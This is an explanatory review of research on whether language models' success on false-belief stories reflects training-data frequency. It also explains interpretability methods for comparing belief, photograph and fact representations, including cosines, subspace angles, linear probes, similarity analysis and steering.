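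It is harder to test whether similar plots explain success, because there is no agreed measure of plot similarity. Such plots may not even be common. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, argue that much ordinary text, such as news, seldom requires readers to track differing beliefs. They generated 1,000 random stories in which people enter rooms, leave them and move objects. Depending on the number of people and moves, 78 to 87 per cent of the stories contained no question on which the characters' beliefs would differ.

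Random stories probably understate the real share, since writers often choose events because somebody doesn't know about them. Even a small share would also be a lot of text. If, hypothetically, only one token in 100,000 belonged to a story about a mistaken character, OLMo 2's main training set of 3.9 trillion tokens would contain 39 million such tokens.

One result from Sclar and colleagues counts against a simple link between frequency and difficulty. If most stories involve no disagreement, questions on which every character agrees should be easier. But GPT-4o answered only 37 per cent of these correctly, against 58 per cent of the questions on which characters differed, and two other models showed the same pattern. Sclar and colleagues had searched for stories that the models got wrong, so the stories were not typical. Still, the result suggests that many errors come from losing track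 of events, regardless of what the characters believe.

Counts of mental-state words have a different weakness. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that writers tend to leave out ordinary events, so text may under-represent them. Few people would write that Sean thinks his keys are in his pocket when they are. A high count of "thinks" may therefore partly reflect a high count of mistaken beliefs, which makes it hard to separate the word's frequency from the kinds of plots it appears in.

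### Where training counts have predicted accuracy

The best-known precedents are several years old and concern skills other than theory of mind. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were more common in their training text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answered factual questions better when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. They also retrained a model without some of those documents, and it did worse on the matching questions. McCoy and colleagues found that models did better on common tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty, and better when the right answer was likely text.

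The first two methods are hard to apply to false beliefs. A researcher can count how often the number 24 occurs, or how many documents mention both a person and that person's birthplace. But Sally's story is a false belief story because of the order of events and who was present, and no single string of words corresponds to that.

McCoy's finding about likely answers applies more directly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman give the example of Anne, who puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves before Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. This would be a frequency effect, but it would come from text about where forks are kept rather than text about mental states.

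### How to search a training corpus

Researchers can count phrases in a model's training data only if the developer has published it. Even then, reading trillions of words for every query would be far too slow. The search tool infini-gram solves this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. This sorting puts all the places where "thinks the keys are" begins next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions in the list give the count. For 3.9 trillion positions, finding each one takes about 42 halvings (2^42 ≈ 4.4 trillion).

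OLMoTrace uses the same kind of index to find long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. Readers can then see the documents those stretches may have come from.

Both tools match exact wording, so they work well for finding leaked test items but poorly for finding similar stories. A search for "thinks" would return "she thinks it's lovely" but miss a story that ends "She went to the basket, but it was empty". To count stories about mistaken people, researchers would have to classify a sample of documents by meaning and check the classifications by hand.

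### Were the 192 passages in the data?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues say they are certain that the 192 passages are absent from the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Their check supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because they searched the full text of only the post-training data, which was about 3 million samples for OLMo 3 alone. They found no exact matches for the complete stories, the two control questions or the first test question.

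For the much larger pretraining data, they relied mainly on the text's sources. They set aside mathematics, code, Wikipedia and academic papers as unlikely to contain the passages. For web pages, they checked the index of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text. The index had seven entries for addresses linked to the study's online records, but none of the saved pages contained the passages, because the crawler had not run the scripts that display the data.

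Academic papers seem hard to rule out as a source. The first study by Trott and colleagues prints both the true belief and false belief versions of Sean's story in full and explains which answer is correct in each. A large collection of papers could easily include that study. Checking known web addresses would also miss copies posted elsewhere. Searching the pretraining text with an index like infini-gram's would be a more direct test.

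A leak of this size would make little difference to the results. Sean's scenario accounts for 16 of the 192 passages, so a model that memorised all 16 answers instead of getting half of them right would raise its overall score by about 4 percentage points. The errors also don't look like the result of memorisation, since the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did so badly on true belief stories with "thinks".

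### How to count mental-state text

No published study seems to have related the amount of mental-state text in training data to accuracy on false belief stories, or trained a model from scratch without such text, though one may exist. In 2025, Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggested as future work training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then comparing their performance on theory-of-mind tests. They credited the idea to Michael Frank. Kouwenhoven and colleagues wrote in 2026 that testing their own explanation still required pretraining without stories in the standard false belief format.

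The cheaper study would leave the model alone and count. A researcher could write the same belief questions with common and rare verbs, such as "thinks", "reckons" and "presumes", and look up how often each occurs in the training data. A regression would then test whether accuracy rises with the count. In outline:

logit P(correct) = a + b × log(count of the verb) + c × log(average frequency of the story's other words) + d × (story length) + topic

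The researcher is interested in b, and includes the other terms because a model may handle any story better if its words are common and worse if many words separate the move from the question. Topic matters because toys and kitchens are common both in published false belief tests and in children's fiction, which often describes what characters think.

Even with these terms, b could mislead, because a rare verb may also lower accuracy on questions that have nothing to do with minds. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly with "thinks" and 60 per cent with "presumes". Suppose it can also say where an object is 95 per cent of the time when somebody in the story "put" it there, but only 75 per cent of the time when somebody "deposited" it. Accuracy is 20 points lower with the rare verb in both cases, so the gap between "thinks" and "presumes" is not evidence of an effect specific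 to minds. The study would need such factual questions as a comparison. It would also need true belief stories, because a verb that merely pushes the model towards the outdated location would raise its score on false beliefs alone.

### How to remove it

A retraining study would give stronger evidence, because the researcher would control what the model learned from. It would need at least three copies of the same model, trained on the same amount of text. One would learn from the complete corpus and one from a corpus without mental-state text. The third would learn from a corpus that had lost an equal amount of other text, matched for topic, length and word frequency. In both reduced corpora, unrelated text would fill the gap. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

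| Training corpus | Belief questions | Factual questions about the same stories |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74% | 92% |
| Without the matched text | 70% | 88% |
| Without mental-state text | 60% | 86% |

Removing mental-state text lowers scores on belief questions by 14 points. Removing the matched text lowers them by 4, so only 10 of those points are due to the mental-state content. The same subtraction for factual questions gives 2 points, leaving about 8 that are specific to belief questions. Without the matched text and the factual questions as controls, the researcher would have reported an effect nearly twice as large.

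Matching would be hard because removing every document that contained "thinks" or "wants" would remove most novels, interviews and forum discussions, leaving little text about people. The model might then fail because it was bad at stories in general. Removing only the sentences with those words would preserve more of the fiction but leave it full of gaps.

It would be unfair to ask a model what Sean "thinks" if its training data never included the word. The passages that end "Sean goes to get the book from the" avoid this problem and would also let the researcher test plots and vocabulary separately. The researcher could remove stories like Sally and Anne's from one corpus but keep ordinary uses of "thinks", then remove mental-state verbs from another but keep stories that show a mistake through action. If similar plots explain success, removing the stories should lower performance more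 than removing the verbs.

Such a study would take a lot of compute, because every copy would have to be fairly large and train for a long time to score clearly above chance on the 192 passages. Scores also fluctuate during training, so a difference of a few points between single runs would mean little. Trott and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on different kinds of text, such as dialogue and essays, as a less precise alternative.

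### What happens when researchers add it

Sclar and colleagues came closest to a completed experiment by training models on additional text after their main training. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories from a list of actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something in private. After each action, it updates its record of the world and each character's beliefs, so the right answers don't depend on a language model's judgement. A question may require theory of mind if its answer depends on which character it is about. "Where does Anne think the apple is?" meets this condition if Beth thinks the apple is somewhere else, but not if everyone agrees.

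Sclar and colleagues trained five models on 85,000 samples each, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the stories had at least one qualifying question. They tested the models on ToMi, an older set of computer-generated stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test, and report that a high share of such stories was crucial for good accuracy.

This is probably better evidence that plots matter than that vocabulary does. The five sets of training data differed in how often characters disagreed, but they may have differed little in how often they used "thinks", because a question can be about what Anne thinks even when everybody agrees. But a model trained only on stories without disagreement could get every answer right by reporting the facts. Its training may have taught it to ignore beliefs, in which case a low score would not show how it would have done without that training.

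Sclar and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after training it on about 80,000 of their examples.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains were largest on ToMi and its successor Hi-ToM, whose stories use some of the same actions as the training stories. They were small or absent on BigToM and FANToM, whose creators used language models to write the material. This would be expected if the model had mainly learned a type of story, but there are other possible reasons. BigToM left less room for improvement, and Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to the length of its items, some of which exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training examples had at most 300.

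The model's accuracy remained high on ExploreToM stories with more people and several more actions than any it had trained on, which suggests that it learned more than a set of plots. A model that stored whole plots should have had more trouble with these stories than one that had learned to update each character's beliefs step by step. However, the new stories used the same kinds of action as the training stories.

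*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a related experiment that uses conversations instead of stories, with simulated users whose mental states shape what they say. One part of the experiment trains Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on different fractions of the data and compares them with unmodified versions. That comparison can show whether scores rise with the amount of such text but not, by itself, whether the same amount of ordinary conversation would have worked as well.

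Both experiments start with models already trained on trillions of words. The added text may teach them something new or only make them use what they had learned before. Neither experiment can show how much a base model's success depends on the mental-state text in its original training data.

### Children and talk about mental states

Developmental psychologists have studied a similar question for decades. Trott and colleagues write that mental verbs, conversation, and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" may help children understand beliefs. The words after "thought" are a sentential complement, which can be false even when the whole sentence is true.

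Brown, Donelan-McCall and Dunn (1996) studied children's conversations with friends, siblings and mothers, and linked talk about mental states to success on false belief tasks. Like a correlation between word counts in a training corpus and a model's success, this link doesn't show that the talk causes the success. Children who already understand beliefs may talk about them more, and families that talk about feelings may differ in many other ways.

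Other researchers therefore tried changing the language that children received. Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) trained children on sentential complements, and Gola (2012) trained them on mental verbs. Both studies are part of a body of work that links such training to better theory of mind. In their later paper, Trott and colleagues caution that not all the evidence connecting language to theory of mind is causal.

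Briefly training a child is closer to fine-tuning a model than to pretraining one. The child already has years of experience with people, and the sentences may draw attention to something the child partly understands. Sclar and colleagues point out that children also live among people whose beliefs matter to them, whereas a language model has no comparable pressure to learn about minds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the child studies, in which language scaffolds the ability to represent other people's beliefs.

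### Why a correlation would not rule out a mechanism

Even if false-belief accuracy rose with the amount of mental-state text in the training data, the model could still have learned to keep track of who saw what, because learning that would also require examples.

Researchers could learn more from which tasks improve after they add mental-state text to the training data than from the correlation between the amount of such text and success. If a model relies on memorised plots, extra stories about objects moved in someone's absence should help mainly with stories of that kind. If it has a mechanism that tracks beliefs, those stories should also improve its answers about misleading labels and false rumours, even without added text about them. Better answers about outdated photographs would also suggest that the mechanism is general rather than specific to beliefs.

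Finding no correlation would be just as hard to interpret. Published corpora are so large that every model may have had enough mental-state text that further differences in the amount would not matter. A poor counting method could also hide a real relationship.

Frequency can affect the answers of even a model that tracks beliefs correctly. In an invented example, a model's log odds for the place where a character left an object are the sum of two terms. The first depends on what she saw, and is +1.5 if she missed the move and −1.5 if she watched it. The second depends on how often the object appears in that place in ordinary text. Anne's fork starts in the kitchen, where forks usually are, so the second term is +2. Her keys move from a drawer to a shelf, and the two places are equally likely, so the second term is 0.

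| Story | Anne missed the move | Anne saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 (right) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 (wrong) | 3.0 |
| Keys | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 (right) | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 (right) | 3.0 |

The model gets both versions of the keys story right but only one version of the fork story, so its accuracy depends on how often forks appear in kitchens. Yet what Anne saw changes the log odds by 3.0 in both stories. A model that relied only on the association between forks and kitchens would also get just one version of the fork story right, but its log odds would be 2 in both versions, so what Anne saw would not change them.

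## How to measure the distance between mental-state and factual content inside a model

Accuracy and log odds describe only a model's answers. To find out whether a model handles Sally's belief the same way it handles an old photograph or a plain fact, researchers have to compare the activations it computes for each. They can treat each set of activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit and measure the angles between directions in that space.

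### Matched stories and the directions they give

The comparison needs stories that vary what Sally believes independently of where the marble is. Four versions are enough.

| Events | Sally believes | The marble is really in |
|---|---|---|
| Anne moves it from basket to box while Sally is away | the basket | the box |
| Anne moves it from basket to box while Sally watches | the box | the box |
| Anne moves it from box to basket while Sally is away | the box | the basket |
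| Anne moves it from box to basket while Sally watches | the basket | the basket |

The researcher writes many sets like this with different people and objects, chooses a layer and a word position, and records the model's activation there for every story. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction:

belief direction = mean(Sally believes basket) − mean(Sally believes box)

Each average contains equal numbers of stories with the marble in the basket and in the box, so the marble's real location cancels out. Grouping the same stories by real location gives a world-state direction. For a photograph direction, the researcher replaces Sally with a camera that takes a picture before or after the marble is moved, then subtracts the average for stories whose picture shows the box from the average for those whose picture shows the basket. Steering vectors are computed with the same kind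 of subtraction, but here the researcher only compares the vectors and does not use them to change the model's activations.

The meaning of a direction depends on what the researcher subtracts. The belief direction above distinguishes the two places Sally might have in mind. Subtracting the true-belief stories from the false-belief ones would instead give a direction for a mismatch between belief and reality. This second direction is probably more useful for choosing between the explanations, because a general mechanism for outdated records should produce a similar direction for outdated photographs. The belief and photograph directions for "basket" against "box" might be similar in any model, because both involve the same two words.

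Word position also matters because, as with the "think" vector, an activation from the last word before the answer may already contain that answer. Belief and photograph questions that both lead to "basket" would then look alike. In part of their study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) avoided this by ending each text with a neutral sentence such as "Consider the cup" and recording the activation at its last word.

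### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions u and v point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

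Suppose a model has only three units, and the subtractions give (2, 1, 0) for belief, (2, 0, 1) for the photograph and (0, 0, 3) for the world state. The cosines are:

Belief and photograph: (4 + 0 + 0) / (√5 × √5) = 0.80

Belief and world state: (0 + 0 + 0) / (√5 × 3) = 0

Photograph and world state: (0 + 0 + 3) / (√5 × 3) ≈ 0.45

The angle is about 37 degrees between belief and photograph, 90 between belief and the world state, and 63 between photograph and the world state. Belief and photograph are close because both depend heavily on the first unit. Photograph also overlaps with the world state through the third unit, while belief does not.

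Now suppose the researcher skips the subtraction and compares average activations, which contain an offset of (10, 10, 10) whatever the text is about. Belief becomes (12, 11, 10) and the world state becomes (10, 10, 13):

(120 + 110 + 130) / (√365 × √369) ≈ 0.98

The offset raises the cosine from 0 to 0.98, although it is unrelated to beliefs or marbles. The cosines for the other two pairs rise to about 0.99 or higher, so all three kinds of content look almost identical. Subtracting matched stories prevents this because the offset is in both averages and cancels. Subtracting the average over all the stories, called centring, also removes the offset, but the cosines then describe each kind of content relative to that average.

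In real models the problem may come from a few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that between one and five dimensions produced most of the variation in similarity in the language models of that time. Removing one often completely changed which words looked alike, though these dimensions had little influence on the models' behaviour. The paper recommends standardising the activations, for instance by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Today's models are very different, but the check takes very little computation.

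### Angles between subspaces

One direction may not be enough to describe what a model represents about beliefs. The model might use one direction to distinguish basket from box and another to distinguish kitchen from garden. Together, these directions span a subspace, just as two different directions on a table top span its surface.

A single angle can't fully describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other, so mathematicians use a list of principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) gives a formula that produces the whole list at once. If the columns of the matrices S and T are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

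cos θₖ = σₖ(SᵀT)

where σₖ is the k-th largest singular value, a quantity that standard software computes. Angles of zero count the dimensions that the subspaces share. If every angle is 90 degrees, the subspaces are perpendicular, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains.

Suppose belief content uses units 1 and 2 and photograph content uses units 1 and 3. The singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees, and the two kinds of content share one dimension. This overlap would be unremarkable in a three-unit model, because any two planes in three dimensions share at least a line. But among 4,000 units, two randomly chosen eight-dimensional subspaces would usually have a largest cosine below 0.1.

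### Testing a belief probe on photographs and facts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. For an activation a, it computes a score:

score = w · a + b

A positive score means "basket" and a negative one means "box". Training chooses the weights w and threshold b that give the most right answers. The probes in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), for example, read characters' beliefs from attention heads.

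To measure transfer, the researcher trains a probe on belief stories and tests it, unchanged, on photograph stories. Suppose it gets 95 per cent right on new belief stories and 80 per cent on photographs, where guessing would get 50. A probe trained on photographs might itself manage only 82 per cent on new photographs. The belief probe has then achieved almost all that was possible:

(80 − 50) / (82 − 50) ≈ 0.94

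If the photograph probe had scored 95 per cent, the ratio would be only 0.67. The researcher should also train a probe on photographs and test it on beliefs, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

The training stories must include true beliefs. In false belief stories with two places, "Sally believes basket" always occurs with "the marble is in the box". A probe trained only on these could learn the real location and reverse it, and would then fail on every true belief story. The probe's threshold may also not carry over from belief stories to photograph stories. If photograph stories have a higher average score for an unrelated reason, the probe may answer "basket" to all of them and be right only 50 per cent of the time, even though w perfectly separates the basket stories from the box stories. Centring each set of stories separately fixes this.

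In the three-unit example, a probe with weights (2, 1, 0) would transfer to photographs but be at chance on the world state. But a probe with the world-state weights, (0, 0, 3), would also classify photographs correctly without noise. Good transfer from beliefs to photographs therefore doesn't show that photographs share content only with beliefs. Testing a world-state probe on the same photographs would reveal their overlap with the world state.

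### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from brain research, asks which stories a model treats as similar to each other. The researcher first makes a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of stories, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes. A common measure, which *Establishing the cognitive signature of human brain networks* also uses, is one minus the correlation between the two activations:

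Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The researcher then ranks the entries for all the pairs and correlates these ranks with those in another table, M:

similarity score = Spearman(D, M)

M can contain predictions from a hypothesis. The example below uses four invented stories in which a belief or a photograph is either outdated or current. Zero in the last two columns means that the hypothesis predicts similar activations.

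| Pair of stories | Measured D | If belief versus photograph matters | If outdated versus current matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated belief, current belief | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Outdated belief, outdated photograph | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outdated belief, current photograph | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Current belief, outdated photograph | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Current belief, current photograph | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Outdated photograph, current photograph | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

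The rank correlation is 0 for the hypothesis that separates beliefs from photographs and 0.83 for the one that separates outdated from current records. This model would be grouping stories by whether a record is out of date, as the general-mechanism explanation predicts.

M can also be a second table of measurements, which lets a researcher compare the pattern among belief stories with the pattern among matching photograph stories. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing patterns removes the need to match the units of two brains or networks. This advantage doesn't apply within one model, because unit 17 is the same unit for both kinds of story. The method also discards information about which units the model used.

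Centred kernel alignment has the same limitation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers and networks. Put the activations for one set of examples in a matrix X and those for the other in Y, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and centre every column. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

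where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The definition requires activations for "the same n examples" because the formula pairs each row of X with the same-numbered row of Y. This is easy when comparing two layers on the same stories. A belief story and a photograph story are different texts, so the researcher has to write them as pairs, for instance with the same marble, basket and move. Without a good reason for the pairing, the score is meaningless, because it depends on which stories are paired. If a single unit gives (1, 1, −1, −1) for four belief stories and (1, 1, −1, −1) for their photograph partners, the score is 1. Listing the same photograph stories in another order, so that their activations are (1, −1, 1, −1), changes the score to 0.

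If the photograph values came from a different unit, the score would still be 1, even though the belief and photograph directions would be perpendicular. Two entirely separate components could therefore get a perfect score if they responded in the same pattern. Cosines, subspace angles and probe transfer test more directly whether beliefs have their own mechanism.

The number of passages matters too. Kornblith and colleagues proved that some older measures can't distinguish between representations when there are at least as many units as examples, as with 4,000 units and 192 passages. Their own measure still works, but with so few passages it can give high scores for unrelated activations. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) mentions an unbiased version of it.

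### Wording, length, difficulty and chance

After matched subtraction, the belief direction still reflects wording such as "watches" and "while Sally is away". If the photograph stories use some of the same words, that alone may make the two directions close. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes belief representations as sensitive even to prompt changes that should not matter, so it is better to measure the distance with several wordings.

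Steele and colleagues measured how much probe accuracy depended on wording. Their texts gave an object one colour in reality and another in a belief, a painting, the past or some other context, and the probes had to identify the second colour. With one fixed sentence for each context, the probes were 89 to 95 per cent accurate. With four different sentences, accuracy fell to between 69 and 84 per cent, still far above the 25 to 27 per cent for shuffled labels. Some of the original accuracy probably came from the fixed sentences, though varied text is also harder to learn from.

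Longer stories put more words between the important event and the point where the researcher records the activation. When Steele and colleagues described two objects, probes read the right object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other's, and this gap disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. If belief stories were longer than photograph stories, researchers could mistake a weaker signal for a difference in content.

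Difficulty can have a similar effect. If a model is less certain about beliefs than about photographs, the directions may partly reflect its uncertainty. Researchers can limit the comparison to stories whose questions the model answers correctly with similar log odds.

A researcher who tests many layers can find a striking cosine by chance. Early layers mostly reflect the words in the story and late layers mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a high cosine in either may have little to do with beliefs. It is safer to choose the layer using one set of stories and measure the cosine on another, or to report the results for every layer.

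A less obvious problem is that using the same story to compute both directions can bias the cosine between them. Suppose the researcher gets the belief direction by subtracting the activations for the second story in the table above from those for the first, and the world-state direction by subtracting the activations for the first from those for the fourth. The first story then counts positively in one direction and negatively in the other, so the cosine would be about −0.5 even if the activations were pure noise. Using all four versions to compute each direction removes this bias.

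A cosine also has to be compared with a baseline. Two random directions among 4,000 units usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so 0.1 can be small and still be unlikely to arise by chance. But random directions are a weak baseline, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A better baseline comes from shuffling the "basket" and "box" labels many times and recomputing the directions and their cosine each time. One shuffle is not enough, because random controls can differ widely. In a steering test by Steele and colleagues, three random vectors changed the model's choice between 2 and 57 per cent of the time under the same procedure.

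Noise also limits how high a cosine can be. Suppose the belief directions from two halves of the stories have a cosine of 0.5, and the photograph directions are equally noisy. A cosine of 0.45 between the belief and photograph directions is then close to the maximum.

### Theory-of-mind and safety directions in Llama-3-8B

In March 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues used cosines to compare theory of mind with safety training in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. They built a theory-of-mind direction for Meta's Llama-3-8B by subtracting activations for incorrect answers about characters' mental states from those for correct answers. Their safety direction was the difference between activations for refusing 260 harmful requests and for complying with them. The example responses all end with "It is because", and the researchers recorded the activation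 at the last word. Since that word is the same in every response, it can't account for the directions.

At layer 32, the last layer, the angle between the two directions was 85 degrees (cosine about 0.09) in the base model and 77 degrees (cosine about 0.22) in the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning changed the average cosine across all 32 layers by only 0.001 (p = 0.956). The method did detect a larger change for a direction based on attributing minds to things such as robots and animals. Its angle with safety grew from 97 to 122 degrees, and the average cosine fell by 0.167. There was no significant change for statements about other properties of the same robots and animals, such as durability.

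"Almost unrelated" is a fair description of 85 degrees, though 0.22 is well above what two random directions would give. The 0.001 figure is the change during instruction tuning, not how close the directions were beforehand.

The theory-of-mind direction may also partly represent correctness in general rather than mental states. It separates correct from incorrect answers, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models represent truth itself as an approximately linear direction. The benchmark that Kim and colleagues used includes factual statements about the same stories, such as one about whether Arthur told Marta to go to HR. Comparing the theory-of-mind direction with one built from correct and incorrect answers to these factual statements would show how much of it reflects correctness alone.

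### Why closeness does not show shared use

Two kinds of content can be close together in a part of the model that has no effect on the answers. In the three-unit example, belief and photograph have a cosine of 0.80 because both rely on unit 1. If later layers answered belief questions from unit 2 and photograph questions from unit 3, unit 1 would affect neither answer, and only an intervention such as disabling it could show this.

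In another comparison, an attention head's similarity to brain signals was a poor guide to its importance for the model's performance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attention heads with human brain recordings on a pattern-completion task. The heads that most resembled the brain signals included a group that responded to novelty, but removing this group had little effect on performance. Heads that responded to repetition contributed modestly.

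Sahin (2026) combined similarity analysis with interventions on matched belief and photograph prompts in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. Steele, Wen and Han used the same combination to study beliefs and facts in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their texts resemble "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by a question about Anna or about the cup. They copied part of an activation from one text into the model's run on another. The copied part lay in a subspace trained to change the answer.

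At the position of the colour, a subspace trained on answers about belief also changed answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its original effect. At the last word of the question, separate subspaces selected the believed colour and the real colour. The largest cosine between them was 0.19 to 0.28, and using the wrong one had at most 28 per cent of the right one's effect. Measuring only one position would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion, because belief and fact were nearly interchangeable at the first position and nearly perpendicular at the second, in the same models.

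At the colour word, a probe distinguished believed colours from real ones with perfect accuracy. But the same subspace at that position controlled the answer in both cases, so the model apparently used this distinction elsewhere, if at all.

Low cosines can also be misleading. The researchers trained one subspace on beliefs that the text stated and another on beliefs that the model had to infer from what someone saw. The three largest cosines between the two subspaces were 0.53 to 0.59, and the rest were below 0.1. In base models, each subspace still had 74 to 97 per cent of its usual effect when applied to the other kind of belief.

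Their other study found an even larger gap between geometric similarity and causal effect. The researchers subtracted activations for reality from those for beliefs, paintings, hypothetical situations and other contexts. The resulting directions had average cosines of about 0.3 in two model families and 0.46 in a third, and steering with them worked no better than steering with random vectors. But a subspace trained to control answers in one context also controlled them in the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect in its own context, the average effects in other contexts were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 for the three families.

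Belief contexts were no further from hypothetical ones than other contexts were from each other. This favours a general mechanism for keeping alternative versions of a fact apart, and it means that separate subspaces for belief and reality are not evidence of a mechanism specific to mental states.

However, a trained subspace could change answers by a route the model doesn't normally use. The researchers checked for this in the belief and reality subspaces by removing them during ordinary runs. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the subspace that selects beliefs lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The evidence for a general mechanism is weaker, because transfer between contexts was shown in models with about 3 billion parameters, given short sentences that state every colour outright. Sally's story requires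 a model to infer what she believes, and that inference could still depend on something specific to minds.

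## Reading a character's belief and the true state of the world separately

If a language model keeps track of what Sally believes, an experimenter should be able to read her belief from its activations, separately from the marble's real location. The colour experiments by Steele and colleagues mostly used texts that stated the belief outright. Other teams have trained linear probes on stories in which the model has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw.

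### How to train and test a belief probe

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, by Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang, uses stories from BigToM, which GPT-4 wrote by filling in templates. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In the last sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and gave each text two labels, one for whether Noor believes the statement and one for whether it is true.

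| Noor | Statement | Matches her belief? | Matches the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Misses the swap | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| Misses the swap | Oat milk | Yes | No |

They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained a separate probe on each head for each label. To train a probe, they converted its score, a weighted sum of the numbers in the output, to a probability:

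P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77. The penalty is then −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, if the right label is "yes", and −ln 0.23, or about 1.5, if it is "no". Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty. The researchers then test the probe on texts it was not trained on, where guessing would be right half the time.

The labels for Noor's belief and the true state of the world agree in half the rows. A probe that had learned only the true state would therefore predict her belief with 50 per cent accuracy, so higher accuracy can't come from reading the true state alone.

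Noor's belief is also harder for a linear probe to read. To read the facts, the probe needs to detect only whether the statement describes the milk before or after the swap. To read her belief, it also needs to detect whether she saw the swap, and neither piece of information is useful alone. A linear probe adds up evidence, so one piece can't reverse the meaning of another. If a head carried only these two pieces separately, the best possible linear probe would get three of the four rows right, or 75 per cent. A score clearly above 75 per cent would suggest that the model had already combined them.

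### The heads that carry each kind of information

Zhu, Zhang and Wang mainly studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers. They averaged each probe's accuracy over 100 random splits of the stories into training and test sets.

| What the probe reads | Best head | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.8% | 50% |
| The character's belief | Layer 10, head 16 | 78.3% | 50% |
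| Both labels at once | Layer 12, head 27 | 79.0% | 25% |

Attention heads in many layers encoded the true state of the world, and the ten that did so best were in layers 13 to 15. Most heads were no better than chance on the character's belief, and the ten best for belief were all in layer 10. The best belief head did almost as well on false beliefs (76.2 per cent) as on true ones (80.7 per cent). DeepSeek-7B, the other model in the study, was similarly biased towards the true state of the world.

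The result for beliefs is less secure than the result for the facts. The main text reports over 80 per cent accuracy for the best belief heads, but none averaged more than 78.3 per cent over the 100 splits, only slightly above 75 per cent. The difference from 75 per cent was statistically significant for all ten heads, but the splits reused the same stories, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

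The probe that reads both labels at once is weaker evidence of a belief, although it looks more impressive. Each row of the table has a different pair of labels, so a linear probe could identify the row from whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names, even if the model never combined those two facts. Non-linear probes were more accurate overall, but they can combine the facts themselves, so their success doesn't show that the model did.

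### Steering along the probe directions

Zhu and colleagues also used the probes' weights as directions for steering the model. They shifted the outputs of its most informative heads (16 in Mistral) along these directions and measured how often it then answered questions about characters' beliefs correctly. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right.

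| Direction | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "matches the belief" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
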